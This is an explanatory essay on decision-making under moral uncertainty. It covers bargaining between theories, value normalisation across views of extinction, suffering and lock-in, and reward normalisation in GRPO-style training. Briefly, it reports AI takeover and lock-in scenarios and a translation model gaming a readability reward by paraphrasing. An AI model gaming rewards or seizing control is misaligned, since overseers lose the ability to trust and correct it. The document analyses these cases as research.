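Many choices don't involve a budget. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a runaway trolley that will kill two people unless someone pushes George, a bystander with a heavy backpack, into its path. The agent has 10 per cent credence in a theory on which she should push him and 90 per cent in one on which pushing him would violate his rights. She must either push him or not, so she can't divide the choice in proportion to her credences.

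Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest holding a lottery in which each delegate's chance of deciding equals the planner's credence in that delegate's theory. Before the draw, the delegates can make deals. Suppose ten giraffes are in one flooding mineshaft and twenty canaries are in another. Blocking one shaft saves every animal in it and drowns those in the other, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. The planner thinks it equally likely that a canary's life matters as much as a giraffe's or a quarter as much.

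| Option | Canaries count equally | Canaries count a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Even lottery between them | 15 | 7.5 |
| Block neither shaft | 18 | 9 |

Both delegates prefer blocking neither shaft to the lottery, so they agree on it. (The paper gives that option values of 16 and 8, which don't quite fit its description of the case, but the deal is the same.)

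In the trolley case no deal is possible, so the agent would have to push George with a probability of 10 per cent. One of the paper's three authors finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". As an alternative, they suggest choosing whatever the lottery would be most likely to select, which means leaving George alone. When no deal is possible, this is the same as My Favourite Option. In the truth-or-lie case it again recommends lying, however serious the lie is on the Kantian theory.

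Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also worry about how their formula handles divisible budgets. If each theory's value rises in proportion to the money its cause receives, the formula rates a 60–40 split and a coin toss for the whole sum, weighted 60–40, as equally good. They doubt that people who like to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin toss. In Kaczmarek and colleagues' version, the budget is split unless both delegates would gain from a change, and neither would gain from the coin toss.

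### When one theory has far more at stake

Multiplying a theory's values doesn't change the outcome of a bargain, so a theory can't dominate the decision just because its stakes are enormous. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who has almost no faith in a religion according to which saving a soul is astronomically better than saving a life. If her credence in the religion is one in a thousand, its delegate can direct a thousandth of her donations, however valuable saving a soul would be.

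The same feature limits the influence of stakes that seem relevant. Suppose George has saved a few thousand dollars for a car and has some credence in Peter Singer's view that he must give it to save a child's life. MacAskill and colleagues roughly estimate that giving the money matters ten to a hundred times as much if Singer is right as keeping it does if he is wrong. On the averaging rule, George should then give everything if his credence in Singer's view is above 10 per cent, and may keep it if his credence is below 1 per cent. Under the bargaining method, a credence of 10 per cent requires him to give only a tenth of the money. Kaczmarek and colleagues see it as an advantage of bargaining that moral doubt doesn't make life so demanding. A defender of averaging could reply that the child's life ought to count for more.

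Bargaining can still reflect which issues matter most within each theory, provided the delegates discuss several issues together. In a case from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The donation matters more under utilitarianism, while the choice about killing matters more under common-sense morality.

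| Combined option | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the delegates bargain over both issues at once, each concedes the issue that matters less to them, so Jenny lets the two die and funds the work on extinction. If they bargain over the issues separately, they have nothing to trade, so she tosses a coin for each. Under each theory, the two tosses have an average value of 0, compared with 9 for the deal.

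The advice therefore depends on how many choices Jenny treats as one. Ideally she would bargain over her whole life, but nobody can do that. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that her options are the plans she can decide on now, which include all four rows of the table. This works if she foresees both choices, but it doesn't help if she has already donated when the choice about killing arises. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to the best form of averaging, partly because of this problem. In the version of their paper published in 2024, they no longer considered it clearly inferior.

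They also show that a bargain can be fanatical if the fallback is bad enough. Suppose the planner has a credence of 0.99 in theory A and 0.01 in theory B. One option is worth 1 on A and 0 on B, the other 0 on A and 1 on B, and the fallback −100 on A and 0 on B. The formula then selects B's option outright, because the fallback is so bad on theory A that A's delegate gives up everything else to avoid it.

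### A worse result on every theory

Gustafsson, who helped defend My Favourite Theory in 2014, later found a flaw that it shares with most of its rivals. Suppose a planner has a credence of ½ in each of two theories, T₁ and T₂. She is about to read a paper that will raise her credence in one theory to 0.6, and it is equally likely to be either one. She will then have to choose between a bold option and a cautious one, whose values depend on what she has read.

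| Theory the paper favours | Option | Value on T₁ | Value on T₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| T₁ | Bold | 5 | 1 |
| T₁ | Cautious | 4 | 4 |
| T₂ | Bold | 1 | 5 |
| T₂ | Cautious | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option and the Borda rule all recommend the bold option whichever way the paper turns out, because the theory with a credence of 0.6 always ranks it first. The range and variance rules also recommend it if the planner rescales the theories within each decision, because there are only two options and every theory then has the same gap between them.

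Before she reads the paper, the probability that it favours T₁ and T₁ is true is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Dividing by her credence of 0.5 in T₁ gives a probability of 0.6 that the paper favours T₁ if T₁ is true. Always choosing the bold option is therefore worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on T₁, while always choosing the cautious one is worth 4. By symmetry, the figures for T₂ are the same. The planner is therefore sure to follow a plan that is worse in expectation on every theory she finds credible. Gustafsson has shown this without comparing units of T₁ with units of T₂.

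A planner with a fixed exchange rate can't make this mistake. Suppose she multiplies T₂'s values by *k* and averages. After a paper that favours T₁, the bold option wins only if *k* is below ½, and after a paper that favours T₂, it wins only if *k* is above 2, so no fixed *k* makes her choose the bold option in both cases. More generally, a planner with a fixed rate follows the plan with the highest weighted total, and a plan that is worse on every theory can't have the highest total.

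The paper affects the stakes as well as her credences, which may seem odd. Gustafsson removes this feature by letting a separate random event decide which choice she faces. The bold option is then worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, and the cautious option is worth 6 on both. Choosing by the more credible theory each time is worth 5.3 on each theory, still less than the 6 from always being cautious.

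Another reply is that she should choose a plan in advance and stick to it. Gustafsson objects that she would be ignoring moral evidence and has no reason to give her earlier credences special authority. The first objection is strong if she learns something unexpected, but here she foresaw both possible papers when she made the plan.

Bargaining has the same difficulty. If the delegates meet only after the planner has read the paper, the best they can do is a lottery that picks the bold option with probability 0.6. The lottery is worth 3.64 on each theory, less than the cautious plan. If they meet beforehand, they agree to be cautious in both cases, just as Jenny's delegates reach a better deal by discussing two issues together. The planner then has to keep that deal after the paper gives one delegate a reason to reopen it.

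Variance normalisation also avoids the problem if the planner sets its scale once, over all possible options, because the scale then acts as a fixed exchange rate between the theories. But the scale depends on her fundamental prior, the probabilities she started with, and Gustafsson finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on those probabilities.

He ends up more sympathetic to maximising expected choiceworthiness, although he thinks any exchange rate between theories is arbitrary. He thinks a universal scale would not help, because the usual arguments for a theory don't favour any one multiple of its stakes. But an arbitrary rate that the planner never changes at least protects her from plans that are worse on every theory. In his example, any multiplier between ½ and 2 leads to the cautious plan, so she could make that choice without knowing the exact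 rate.

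## How does the choice of scale reorder extinction, suffering and lock-in risks?

In an essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik considers how two utilitarians would judge the life of Jim, who had an almost painless childhood, developed cancer at 23 and suffered for several months before he died. The first thinks Jim's life contained ten times as much happiness as suffering. The second is a weak negative utilitarian, who gives extra weight to suffering. She thinks his life contained ten times as much suffering as happiness, because he was at times in so much pain that he wished he were dead. Someone who finds both views equally plausible could put them on a common scale in either of two ways.

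| Held equal | First view: happiness, suffering | Second view: happiness, suffering | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | +10, −1 | +10, −100 | −40.5 |
| Suffering | +10, −1 | +0.1, −1 | +4.05 |

Jim's life is bad on balance if the views agree about his happiness, and good on balance if they agree about his suffering. A credence of just over 9 per cent in the negative view is enough to make his life bad in the first row, compared with about 91 per cent in the second.

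Under Tarsney's approach, the choice between these matches would depend on why the person is drawn to the negative view. If she has come to think that extreme pain is worse than she had realised, happiness should matter as much as before, and the first row is right. If she has come to doubt that happiness can make up for much, the second row is right. A planner deciding how much to spend on preventing human extinction faces the same problem on a larger scale, since a future civilisation would also contain both happiness and suffering.

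### Three views of the future

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a planner who splits her credence equally between three utilitarian views. The first sets no limit on value, the second sets an upper and a lower limit, and the third sets only an upper limit.

| View | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
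| Unbounded | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Bounded above and below | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Bounded above only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

Common-sense utopia is a society of a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people who stay within our solar system. On the unbounded view, it is worth very little compared with what humanity could do with the 20 billion galaxies within reach. On the other two views, its value is already most of the way to the upper limit. Here 0.0001 stands for any tiny positive number, and −10,000 for any number far below −1,000.

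The table makes the difference between extinction and the best future the same size on every view, a choice Moorhouse and MacAskill call entirely arbitrary. Two questions show how much depends on this choice. The first is how likely the worst future must be, if the alternative is the best one, before extinction is preferable to taking the risk. The second is what chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is worth as much as a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill answer only the second, and only for their own scale. The other figures below are calculated from their table.

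| Difference held equal on all three views | Chance of the worst future above which extinction is better | Chance of the best future worth a guaranteed common-sense utopia |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.0003 | 0.53 |
| Worst to best | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Worst to extinction | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Extinction to common-sense utopia | 0.31 | 0.0003 |

In the first row, the worst future has an average value of −3,334 and the best has 1. A gamble between them is therefore worse than extinction once the chance of the worst exceeds 1 in 3,335. Nearly all of the −3,334 comes from the view with only an upper limit, which gives the worst future −10,000. The second figure in the row comes from the two views that give common-sense utopia 0.8.

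That view loses most of its influence in the next two rows. Its values run from −10,000 to 1, so if the planner shrinks this range to the same size as the others, almost all of it lies below zero. The view still counts against the worst future but adds almost nothing to the best future's total. In the second row, the best future scores ½, ½ and roughly 0 on the three views, and the worst scores −½, −½ and roughly −1. The totals are 1 and −2, so the planner should take the gamble unless the chance of the worst future is more than a third. In the third row, the totals are 2 and −3, and the threshold is two fifths.

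The 0.40 in the last column of these rows comes almost entirely from the view with both limits. If the planner drops that view and divides her credence between the other two, the figures fall to about 0.0003 and 0.0002. This matters because Moorhouse and MacAskill find a lower limit on value implausible. If a world is already so bad that its value is close to the limit, extra suffering would hardly lower the score, so a view with such a limit could recommend a coin toss between vastly more suffering and just enough happiness to compensate for the suffering that already exists.

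In the last row, the planner has to multiply the unbounded view's values by 10,000 to make common-sense utopia as valuable on that view as on the others. The best future is then worth 10,000 on the unbounded view and 1.25 on the other two. She should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 1 in 3,000 chance of the best future, even though this is a terrible trade on two of her three views.

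Some of these results depend on the placeholders. If the worst future scores −1,000,000 instead of −10,000 on the third view, the first threshold falls to 0.000003 in the top row and 0.008 in the bottom row, but stays the same in the middle two rows. If common-sense utopia also becomes a hundred times less valuable on the unbounded view, the bottom row returns to 0.31. These two values might well change together, because both depend on how much larger the reachable universe is than one solar system.

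### Matching the views in pairs

Moorhouse and MacAskill also try to match the views by using the choices on which the views agree. On both the unbounded view and the view with only an upper limit, twice as much suffering is twice as bad, and the two views agree about every choice that involves only bad things. It is therefore natural to treat the worst future as equally bad on both. The two views with an upper limit agree about every choice between good futures, so it is natural to treat the best future as equally good on those two views.

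Together, these matches multiply the unbounded view's values by 10,000 and leave the others as they are in the essay's table. The thresholds are then 0.33 and 0.0003. The first match treats the unbounded view and the view with only an upper limit like the two utilitarians who agree about Jim's suffering, and it likewise favours the view on which the future contains more good. A planner would also have a reason to match the two views on ordinary happiness instead. Her results would be closer to the bottom row of the table, where the views are matched on common-sense utopia.

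The essay compares two policies. A safety-focused policy has a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, a 5 per cent chance of a near-best future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. An upside-focused policy has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. If we treat the near-best future as the best outcome and dystopia as the worst, with the distance from extinction to the best future as one unit, the safety-focused policy scores 0.53 on the essay's first scale and the upside-focused policy scores −333. On the pairwise scale, they score 0.05 and 0.50. Moorhouse and MacAskill also tried scaling by variance, using their own numerical assumptions, and found the policies almost equally attractive, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

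The choice of scale can also reverse the order of priorities. Suppose three grants cost the same. One lowers the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point, another lowers the chance of being stuck forever in common-sense utopia by 2 points, and the third lowers the chance of the worst future by 0.01 points. Each grant raises the chance of the best future by the same amount as it lowers the chance of the other outcome. The table gives the value of each grant relative to the extinction grant.

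| Difference held equal | Extinction grant | Lock-in grant | Suffering grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 1 | 0.93 | 33 |
| Worst to best | 1 | 1.20 | 0.030 |
| Worst to extinction | 1 | 1.20 | 0.025 |
| Extinction to common-sense utopia | 1 | 2.00 | 0.032 |

On the first scale, the suffering grant ranks first and the lock-in grant last. The order is reversed on the other three scales. The planner's credences and her beliefs about what the grants achieve are the same in every row.

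### Is avoiding catastrophe enough?

The extinction grant did well partly on the assumption that a surviving humanity would reach the best future. If survival leads only to common-sense utopia, the grant's value falls from 1 to 0.53, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.0003 in the four rows. So the importance of preventing extinction depends on what comes afterwards, and some planners might do more good by trying to improve the future that follows survival.

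The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the opposite emphasis in a rule of thumb he called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is anything that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, so it could be an inescapable global tyranny that kills no one. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues against making avoiding such catastrophes the only priority, using an example in which terrorists have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less moral diversity, making future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all times.

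If that civilisation would otherwise be worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. The paper divides the effect into two parts. The lower risk of catastrophe adds 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the change in the value of a surviving civilisation is 95 − 100 = −5. Under Maxipok, the planner considers only the first part and so supports the government.

The example assumes that everyone agrees on the 5 per cent. Suppose instead that the planner gives equal credence to the unbounded view, which puts the loss at 5 per cent, and a more tolerant bounded view, which puts it at 0.5 per cent. The government is then worse by 4 per cent of the future's value on the unbounded view and better by 0.5 per cent on the bounded one. She should support it only if the future has more than eight times as much value at stake on the bounded view. Suppose that future is common-sense utopia.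 If the two views are scaled to agree on the difference in value between extinction and common-sense utopia, the stakes are equal and she should oppose the government. If they are scaled to agree on the difference between extinction and the best future, the stakes are 8,000 times higher on the bounded view and she should support it.

*Beyond Existential Risk* accepts that Maxipok would be right if almost every possible future were either very good or nearly worthless, because a planner could then do little except shift probability from one group to the other. The paper considers three reasons for expecting this and rejects them all. One is that any decent society will eventually reach the best arrangement. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of changing his mind. Another is that the best uses of resources may be so much better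 than all others that only a future devoted to them is worth much. The paper takes no position on whether this is true, but points out that even if it is, rival groups might divide up the stars and some might use their share well and others badly, so the total value could fall anywhere between the two extremes.

The remaining reason is that value may have an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would come close to. The paper argues that badness probably has no such limit. If all the solar system's resources went into supporting beings in excruciating pain, ten times as many of those beings would seem about ten times as bad. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach, so if a common-sense utopia around one star is close to the upper limit, the worst feasible future is more than 10²² times further from zero than the best one. Survival would then have negative expected value if the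 chance of that worst future were even slightly above one in 10²². This is the same as the first threshold, for someone who is certain that value has only an upper limit.

A planner who is unsure whether futures fall into two groups should normally expect a spread of values, because averaging a two-group distribution with a more even one fills in the middle. The exception is when much more is at stake on the views that imply two groups. The paper tests this for views with an upper limit on value, using five normalisation rules. Under the range and best-to-zero rules, the best future is equally good whether or not value has an upper limit. Under the other three, it is worse on the limited view, provided that view's worst outcomes are further from zero than its best. So none of the rules gives Maxipok the support it needs. More does depend on the best future if the best uses of resources are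 exceptionally good, at least under the variance and standard value rules, but that argument faces the regress of ever more extreme views.

One reader of *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, objected that Bostrom offered only a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. The same reader suggested that most lasting changes for the worse would eliminate over 90 per cent of the future's value, and so would count as existential catastrophes. But whether a change is that bad can depend on the view and the scale. Being stuck in common-sense utopia loses 99.99 per cent of the possible value on the unbounded view and 20 per cent on the bounded ones. The average loss is 47 per cent on the first scale in the table and 99.97 per cent on the last.

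Another reader thought that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in. This is a good practical reason to keep a simple common goal, whichever scale is right.

### Will anything except extinction last?

Another argument for focusing on extinction is that the effects of everything else fade over time. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) finds it very hard to see how anything we do now could predictably affect the world in trillions of years, whereas extinction is plainly permanent. She nevertheless thinks longtermists have turned towards other risks, especially extreme concentrations of power. She attributes this partly to AI systems understanding human intentions better than many people expected, and to AI advancing gradually enough for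 someone to plan to seize control of it but too fast for governments to adapt. She also suspects that fashion played a part.

*Beyond Existential Risk* considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. An AI system given the task of enforcing a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups and check later versions against the original, so unlike a dictator, it need not die or change its aims. Space settlement could also make today's divisions permanent if a group that holds a star system can defend it against much stronger attackers. In a comment on Hutchinson's post, MacAskill estimated a less than 1 per cent chance that an event before 2100 will prevent Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars. He estimated a more than 50 per cent chance of an event that meaningfully changes the long-term value of civilisation, though he accepted that this figure is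 lower for changes we can predict.

An event that is fifty times as likely as another but does a fiftieth of the damage is equally important, provided we can do as much about it. MacAskill's figures are therefore a strong reason to pay attention to lock-in for anyone who thinks surviving civilisations could differ greatly in value. The reason is weaker for someone who believes that almost any free and prosperous future is close to the best possible.

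### The case for putting suffering first

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes suffering risks as possible futures with vastly more suffering than all of history so far, for example because trillions of artificial minds do computational work in terrible conditions. *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage in reducing s-risks* adds that the suffering must also be large relative to what we should otherwise expect. It is therefore partly true by definition that people who care mainly about suffering should prioritize these risks if they can do something about them.

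The argument for this priority is that, as far as we know, very little of the universe contains any suffering. Abolishing all suffering on Earth would therefore prevent far less of it than stopping one civilisation from spreading misery across many galaxies. Someone who cares mainly about suffering should focus on making the worst futures less likely rather than making good ones perfect. She may also have mixed feelings about preventing extinction, because only a surviving civilisation can settle space.

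A future can be mostly happy and still contain a suffering risk. Suppose 98 per cent of people are happy and 2 per cent are miserable, and on the first utilitarian's view each miserable life is as bad as each happy life is good. For every hundred people, that view gives a total of 98 − 2 = 96. The negative view makes suffering a hundred times more important relative to happiness. If happiness has the same value on both views, the negative view's total is 98 − 200 = −102, and the average of the two totals is −3. If suffering has the same value on both, the negative view's total is 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, and the average is about +47. The planner should therefore regard this future as slightly worse than extinction on the first scale and as very good on the second.

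The usual reply is that very good futures are more likely than very bad ones because people will try to bring about good ones. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* was written to argue that preventing extinction might do harm, but one of its authors ends up accepting this reply. He finds it hard to imagine a powerful AI system designed to produce as much disvalue as possible, and thinks the most extreme outcomes account for most of the future's expected value.

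How much this helps depends on the scale. If the only possibilities are the best and worst futures, survival is better than extinction on the last three scales in the table as long as the best future is more than 2, 1.5 or 2.25 times as likely as the worst, respectively. That seems easy to believe if many people want the best future and almost nobody wants the worst. On the first scale, however, the best future must be more than 3,300 times as likely. It is much harder to be confident of that, especially since suffering can be a by-product of something else people want, as it is in factory farming.

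Another reader of *Against Maxipok* doubted that the far future would contain huge numbers of lives not worth living, because people who would rather be dead could end their lives. He made an exception for suffering created deliberately as a threat. His argument is reassuring about beings who can choose whether to go on living, but *No Easy Eutopia* considers futures in which humans own digital minds and can do as they like with them. Such minds might not have that choice.

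Aaron, who co-wrote *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction*, thinks some suffering is so bad that no amount of happiness can make up for it. He would not accept a week of the worst possible torture for any reward, and he knows of no convincing argument that a perfectly rational person who cared only about her own happiness would accept it. We can represent this view in the table by letting the −10,000 fall without limit. The first threshold then falls to zero in the top and bottom rows, so any chance of the worst future makes extinction preferable. In the middle two rows, it remains at a third and two fifths. The worst-to-best and worst-to-extinction scales thus prevent the view from dominating the result, but only by giving happiness under that view almost no weight and treating its worst outcome as no more than about twice as bad as the other views' worst outcomes.

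Even a planner who accepts the first scale has reasons not to welcome extinction. Other people care a great deal about survival, and a compromise between the views would probably favour making the future safer over ending it. Human extinction also would not reliably bring the total to zero. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* points out that wild animals would remain after most catastrophes that killed all humans, and that another species or an alien civilisation might later settle the same stars.

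### Which priorities survive a change of scale?

If every view on its own favours a programme, no choice of scale can make the programme bad overall, because multiplying a gain by a positive number never turns it into a loss. All three of the planner's views rank the worst future last and the best first. Any programme that moves probability from the worst to the best is therefore good on every scale, but how much it matters depends heavily on the scale. Moving one percentage point of probability from the worst future to the best is worth the same as moving 3,335 points from extinction to the best future on the first scale, and 2.5 points on the third.

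AI alignment, or making AI systems pursue the aims we intend, may be a programme of this kind. In his reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill argues that an AI takeover would usually leave the human species alive and almost always be followed by expansion into space. Sustaining humanity takes a tiny fraction of the solar system's resources, so even a slight motive to preserve us would be enough. On this view, alignment mainly affects who guides the future rather than whether there is one. A participant in the March 2025 discussion thread for the Effective Altruism Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* said much the same about nearly all existential risk from AI.

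If that is right, alignment work can reduce all three kinds of risk. An AI system that cares about suffering would avoid pursuing its goals by creating minds in pain, and one that obeys its owners less blindly would be less useful to a dictator. But *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that someone who cared only about keeping some civilisation going would have no reason to work on alignment, since the AI systems that replaced us would continue it.

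Some ways alignment can go wrong also matter more on some scales than on others. A system that pursues a distorted version of human values might create more suffering than one that is indifferent to us. Suppose an indifferent system would produce a future worth nothing, while alignment work leads either to the best future or, through a near miss, to the worst. The work is then a gamble of the kind in the first column of the threshold table. On the last three scales it is worth doing even if almost a third of its results are near misses, but on the first it does more harm than good if more than 1 in 3,335 are. If indifferent systems would themselves cause great suffering, alignment work would prevent more harm and so be worth doing at a higher rate of near misses. A planner who is unsure of the scale should therefore favour work that guards against the worst failures, for example by keeping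 it possible to correct or shut down a system.

The case for preventing extinction by other means, such as better defences against engineered pandemics, depends more on the choice of scale. The unbounded view and the view with both limits favour prevention as long as the best future is more likely than the worst. The view with only an upper limit opposes it if the chance of the worst future is above 1 in 10,001. The planner therefore has to choose a scale or find defences that also make a surviving civilisation more stable and humane.

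Efforts to avoid lock-in are robust if they prevent a tyranny that is worse than the alternatives on every view. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends, among other things, distributing power over advanced AI widely and adding clauses to major treaties that require countries to renew them. But delaying a decision can also leave a terrible outcome possible. Suppose the planner could lock in common-sense utopia today, or leave the future open and get either the best future or the worst. On the first scale, she should leave the future open only if the chance of the worst is below about 1 in 7,000. On the other three, she should leave it open even if that chance is as high as 20, 24 or 31 per cent respectively.

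## How do AI systems combine rival scales, and what must their designers choose?

Engineers who train language models often have to put rival scores on one scale, usually without any moral theory in mind. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers usually want several things, such as answers that are both correct and short, so they use several reward functions. Each function has its own unit, and the engineers have to decide how to add up the scores.

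### Adding first or standardising first

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. When there are several rewards, engineers commonly add them up before standardising the total.

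Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues showed in *MO-GRPO* (2025) that when rewards are added together, the one that varies most dominates the training. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each one's correlation with the advantage is its standard deviation divided by the total's. For two rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, so the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98.

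They also trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model paraphrased the sentence in simpler English instead of translating it into Japanese, and scored 0.99 for readability.

MO-GRPO standardises each reward separately and then adds the results. With two uncorrelated rewards, each has a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. Ichihara and colleagues prove that rescaling any reward leaves the method's ranking of answers unchanged. The Llama model they trained with MO-GRPO improved slightly on both rewards. A language model acting as judge preferred its translations to those of the untrained model 69 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the model trained with GRPO.

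MO-GRPO uses the same arithmetic as variance normalisation, which divides each moral theory's values by their standard deviation. If engineers used the two columns of the truth-or-lie case as rewards, multiplying the utilitarian column by 1,000 would not change how MO-GRPO trains the model.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also standardise rewards before adding them, but they do so to preserve differences between answers that GRPO loses by adding first. Suppose there are two answers and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the better answer earns both rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. GDPO gives −1.41 and 1.41 in that case, so training reinforces the better answer more strongly. In tests on tool use, mathematics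 and coding, models trained with GDPO generally did better than those trained with GRPO.

*Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) applies GDPO to image generation. One reward is a yes-or-no checklist of whether a picture matches its description, and the other is a score for how much people would like it. Training on either reward alone lowered the other, while training on both with GDPO raised both.

### A scale that changes with every prompt

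Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord wanted to set the scale once, over all the options a decision-maker might face. GDPO and MO-GRPO reset it for every prompt, using only the model's answers to that prompt, so the exchange rate between rewards depends on what the model writes. An invented example with one reward for honesty and one for safety shows what can go wrong.

| Answer | Honesty | Safety | Sum | Honesty, standardised | Safety, standardised | Advantage |
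|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 1.45 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 0.69 | −0.31 |
| C | 0.5 | −20 | −19.5 | 0 | −1.15 | −1.15 |

Training makes A more likely and B less likely, although B has the higher sum. C is so unsafe that standardising shrinks the difference in safety between A and B. Once the model stops writing C, its groups contain only A and B. The two standardised rewards then cancel exactly, so training doesn't move the model back towards B.

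If the two rewards trade places on a second prompt, the model learns to prefer an answer that scores 0 for honesty and 1 for safety over one that scores 3 for honesty and 0 for safety. Its total over the two prompts is then 1 for honesty and 1 for safety, when it could have been 3 for each. Gustafsson found the same flaw in rules that rescale moral theories within each decision. Adding the raw scores avoids this flaw by keeping the exchange rate between the rewards fixed, but that rate is only as good as the units the rewards happen to come in.

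*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that two answers with the same total reward can have different advantages when the rewards are standardised separately. It presents this as a benefit, because the total doesn't show how an answer trades one reward against another. That is reasonable if the original units are arbitrary, but if a designer chose them carefully, standardising discards the information they contain.

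Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that under GRPO the minimum error in the training signal grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks. If one prompt has a hundredth of the variance of another, its minimum error is a hundred times as large, other things being equal. Similarly, if a planner rescales moral theories in each decision and the options hardly differ on one theory, small mistakes in estimating that theory's values could determine the choice.

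### Putting one reward first

Developers often want some rewards to have more influence than others. Liu and colleagues trained a DeepSeek model on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using no more than 4,000 tokens, or word fragments. They wanted correctness to matter more, so they reduced the weight on length. Halving that weight barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit, because a short answer is much easier to produce than a correct one. Egoism had the same advantage over concern for the whole world under the zero-one rule.

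Paying the length reward only for correct answers worked better. The figures below are for AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GDPO with a separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO with a length reward for correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons about this kind of training, gives the same advice after four failed attempts with variants of GDPO. It blames standardisation for weakening the priority of correctness. The runs are weak evidence for that, since the model in one of them learned nothing before the run ran out of memory, even though some rewards were gated.

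A gate removes the need for an exchange rate between correctness and brevity. The counterpart among moral theories is an absolute prohibition, which applies however much is at stake on the other theories. A designer who uses such a prohibition still has to find a scale for the choices it leaves open.

### When the system is unsure what to value

The developers of the systems above know which rewards they want. Other researchers have asked what a system should do when the right reward is uncertain. *Inverse Reward Design*, a 2017 paper, treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted. This leaves the system with many candidate rewards, and it needs a reference point to compare them.

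Adding a constant to all of one candidate's scores doesn't change which plan has the highest average, but it can change which plan is selected by a cautious rule that looks for the best worst case. Suppose one plan scores 10 on the first candidate and 4 on the second, while another scores 6 on both. The cautious rule selects the second plan. If someone adds 10 to all the second candidate's scores, the first plan has a worst case of 10 and wins, although neither candidate's own ranking has changed. Measuring every plan against the same reference, such as doing nothing, cancels the constant but doesn't determine the multiplier.

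*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) had moral theories vote on what a simple agent should do. One of its schemes gives the theories limited budgets of votes, and another is based on variance normalisation. The paper compares such schemes in four versions of the trolley problem, each laid out on a grid. The trolley moves one step to the right each turn, towards X people on the track. Depending on the version, the agent may be able to divert it towards a bystander or stop it by pushing a large man in front of it. Raising X raises the stakes for a utilitarian but does not make pushing the man a worse violation, so varying X tests whether a scheme responds to stakes.

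In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue that a theory's weight should also depend on the situation. Consequentialist theories, for example, assume that an agent can predict the effects of its actions, which it often can't. They show that a system that accounts for such factors can violate the weak Pareto principle, which forbids choosing an option if every theory ranks some other option higher.

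In a simple example, a consequentialist theory scores two options 3 and 2, and a duty-based theory scores them 9 and 8, so both theories favour the first option. The system gives the consequentialist theory a weight of 0.8 when it scores the first option, because that option's effects are predictable, and 0.2 when it scores the second, whose effects are not. If the duty-based theory gets the remaining weight, the first option scores 4.2 and the second 6.8, so the system chooses the option that both theories rank lower.

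- First option: 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 9 = 4.2
- Second option: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8

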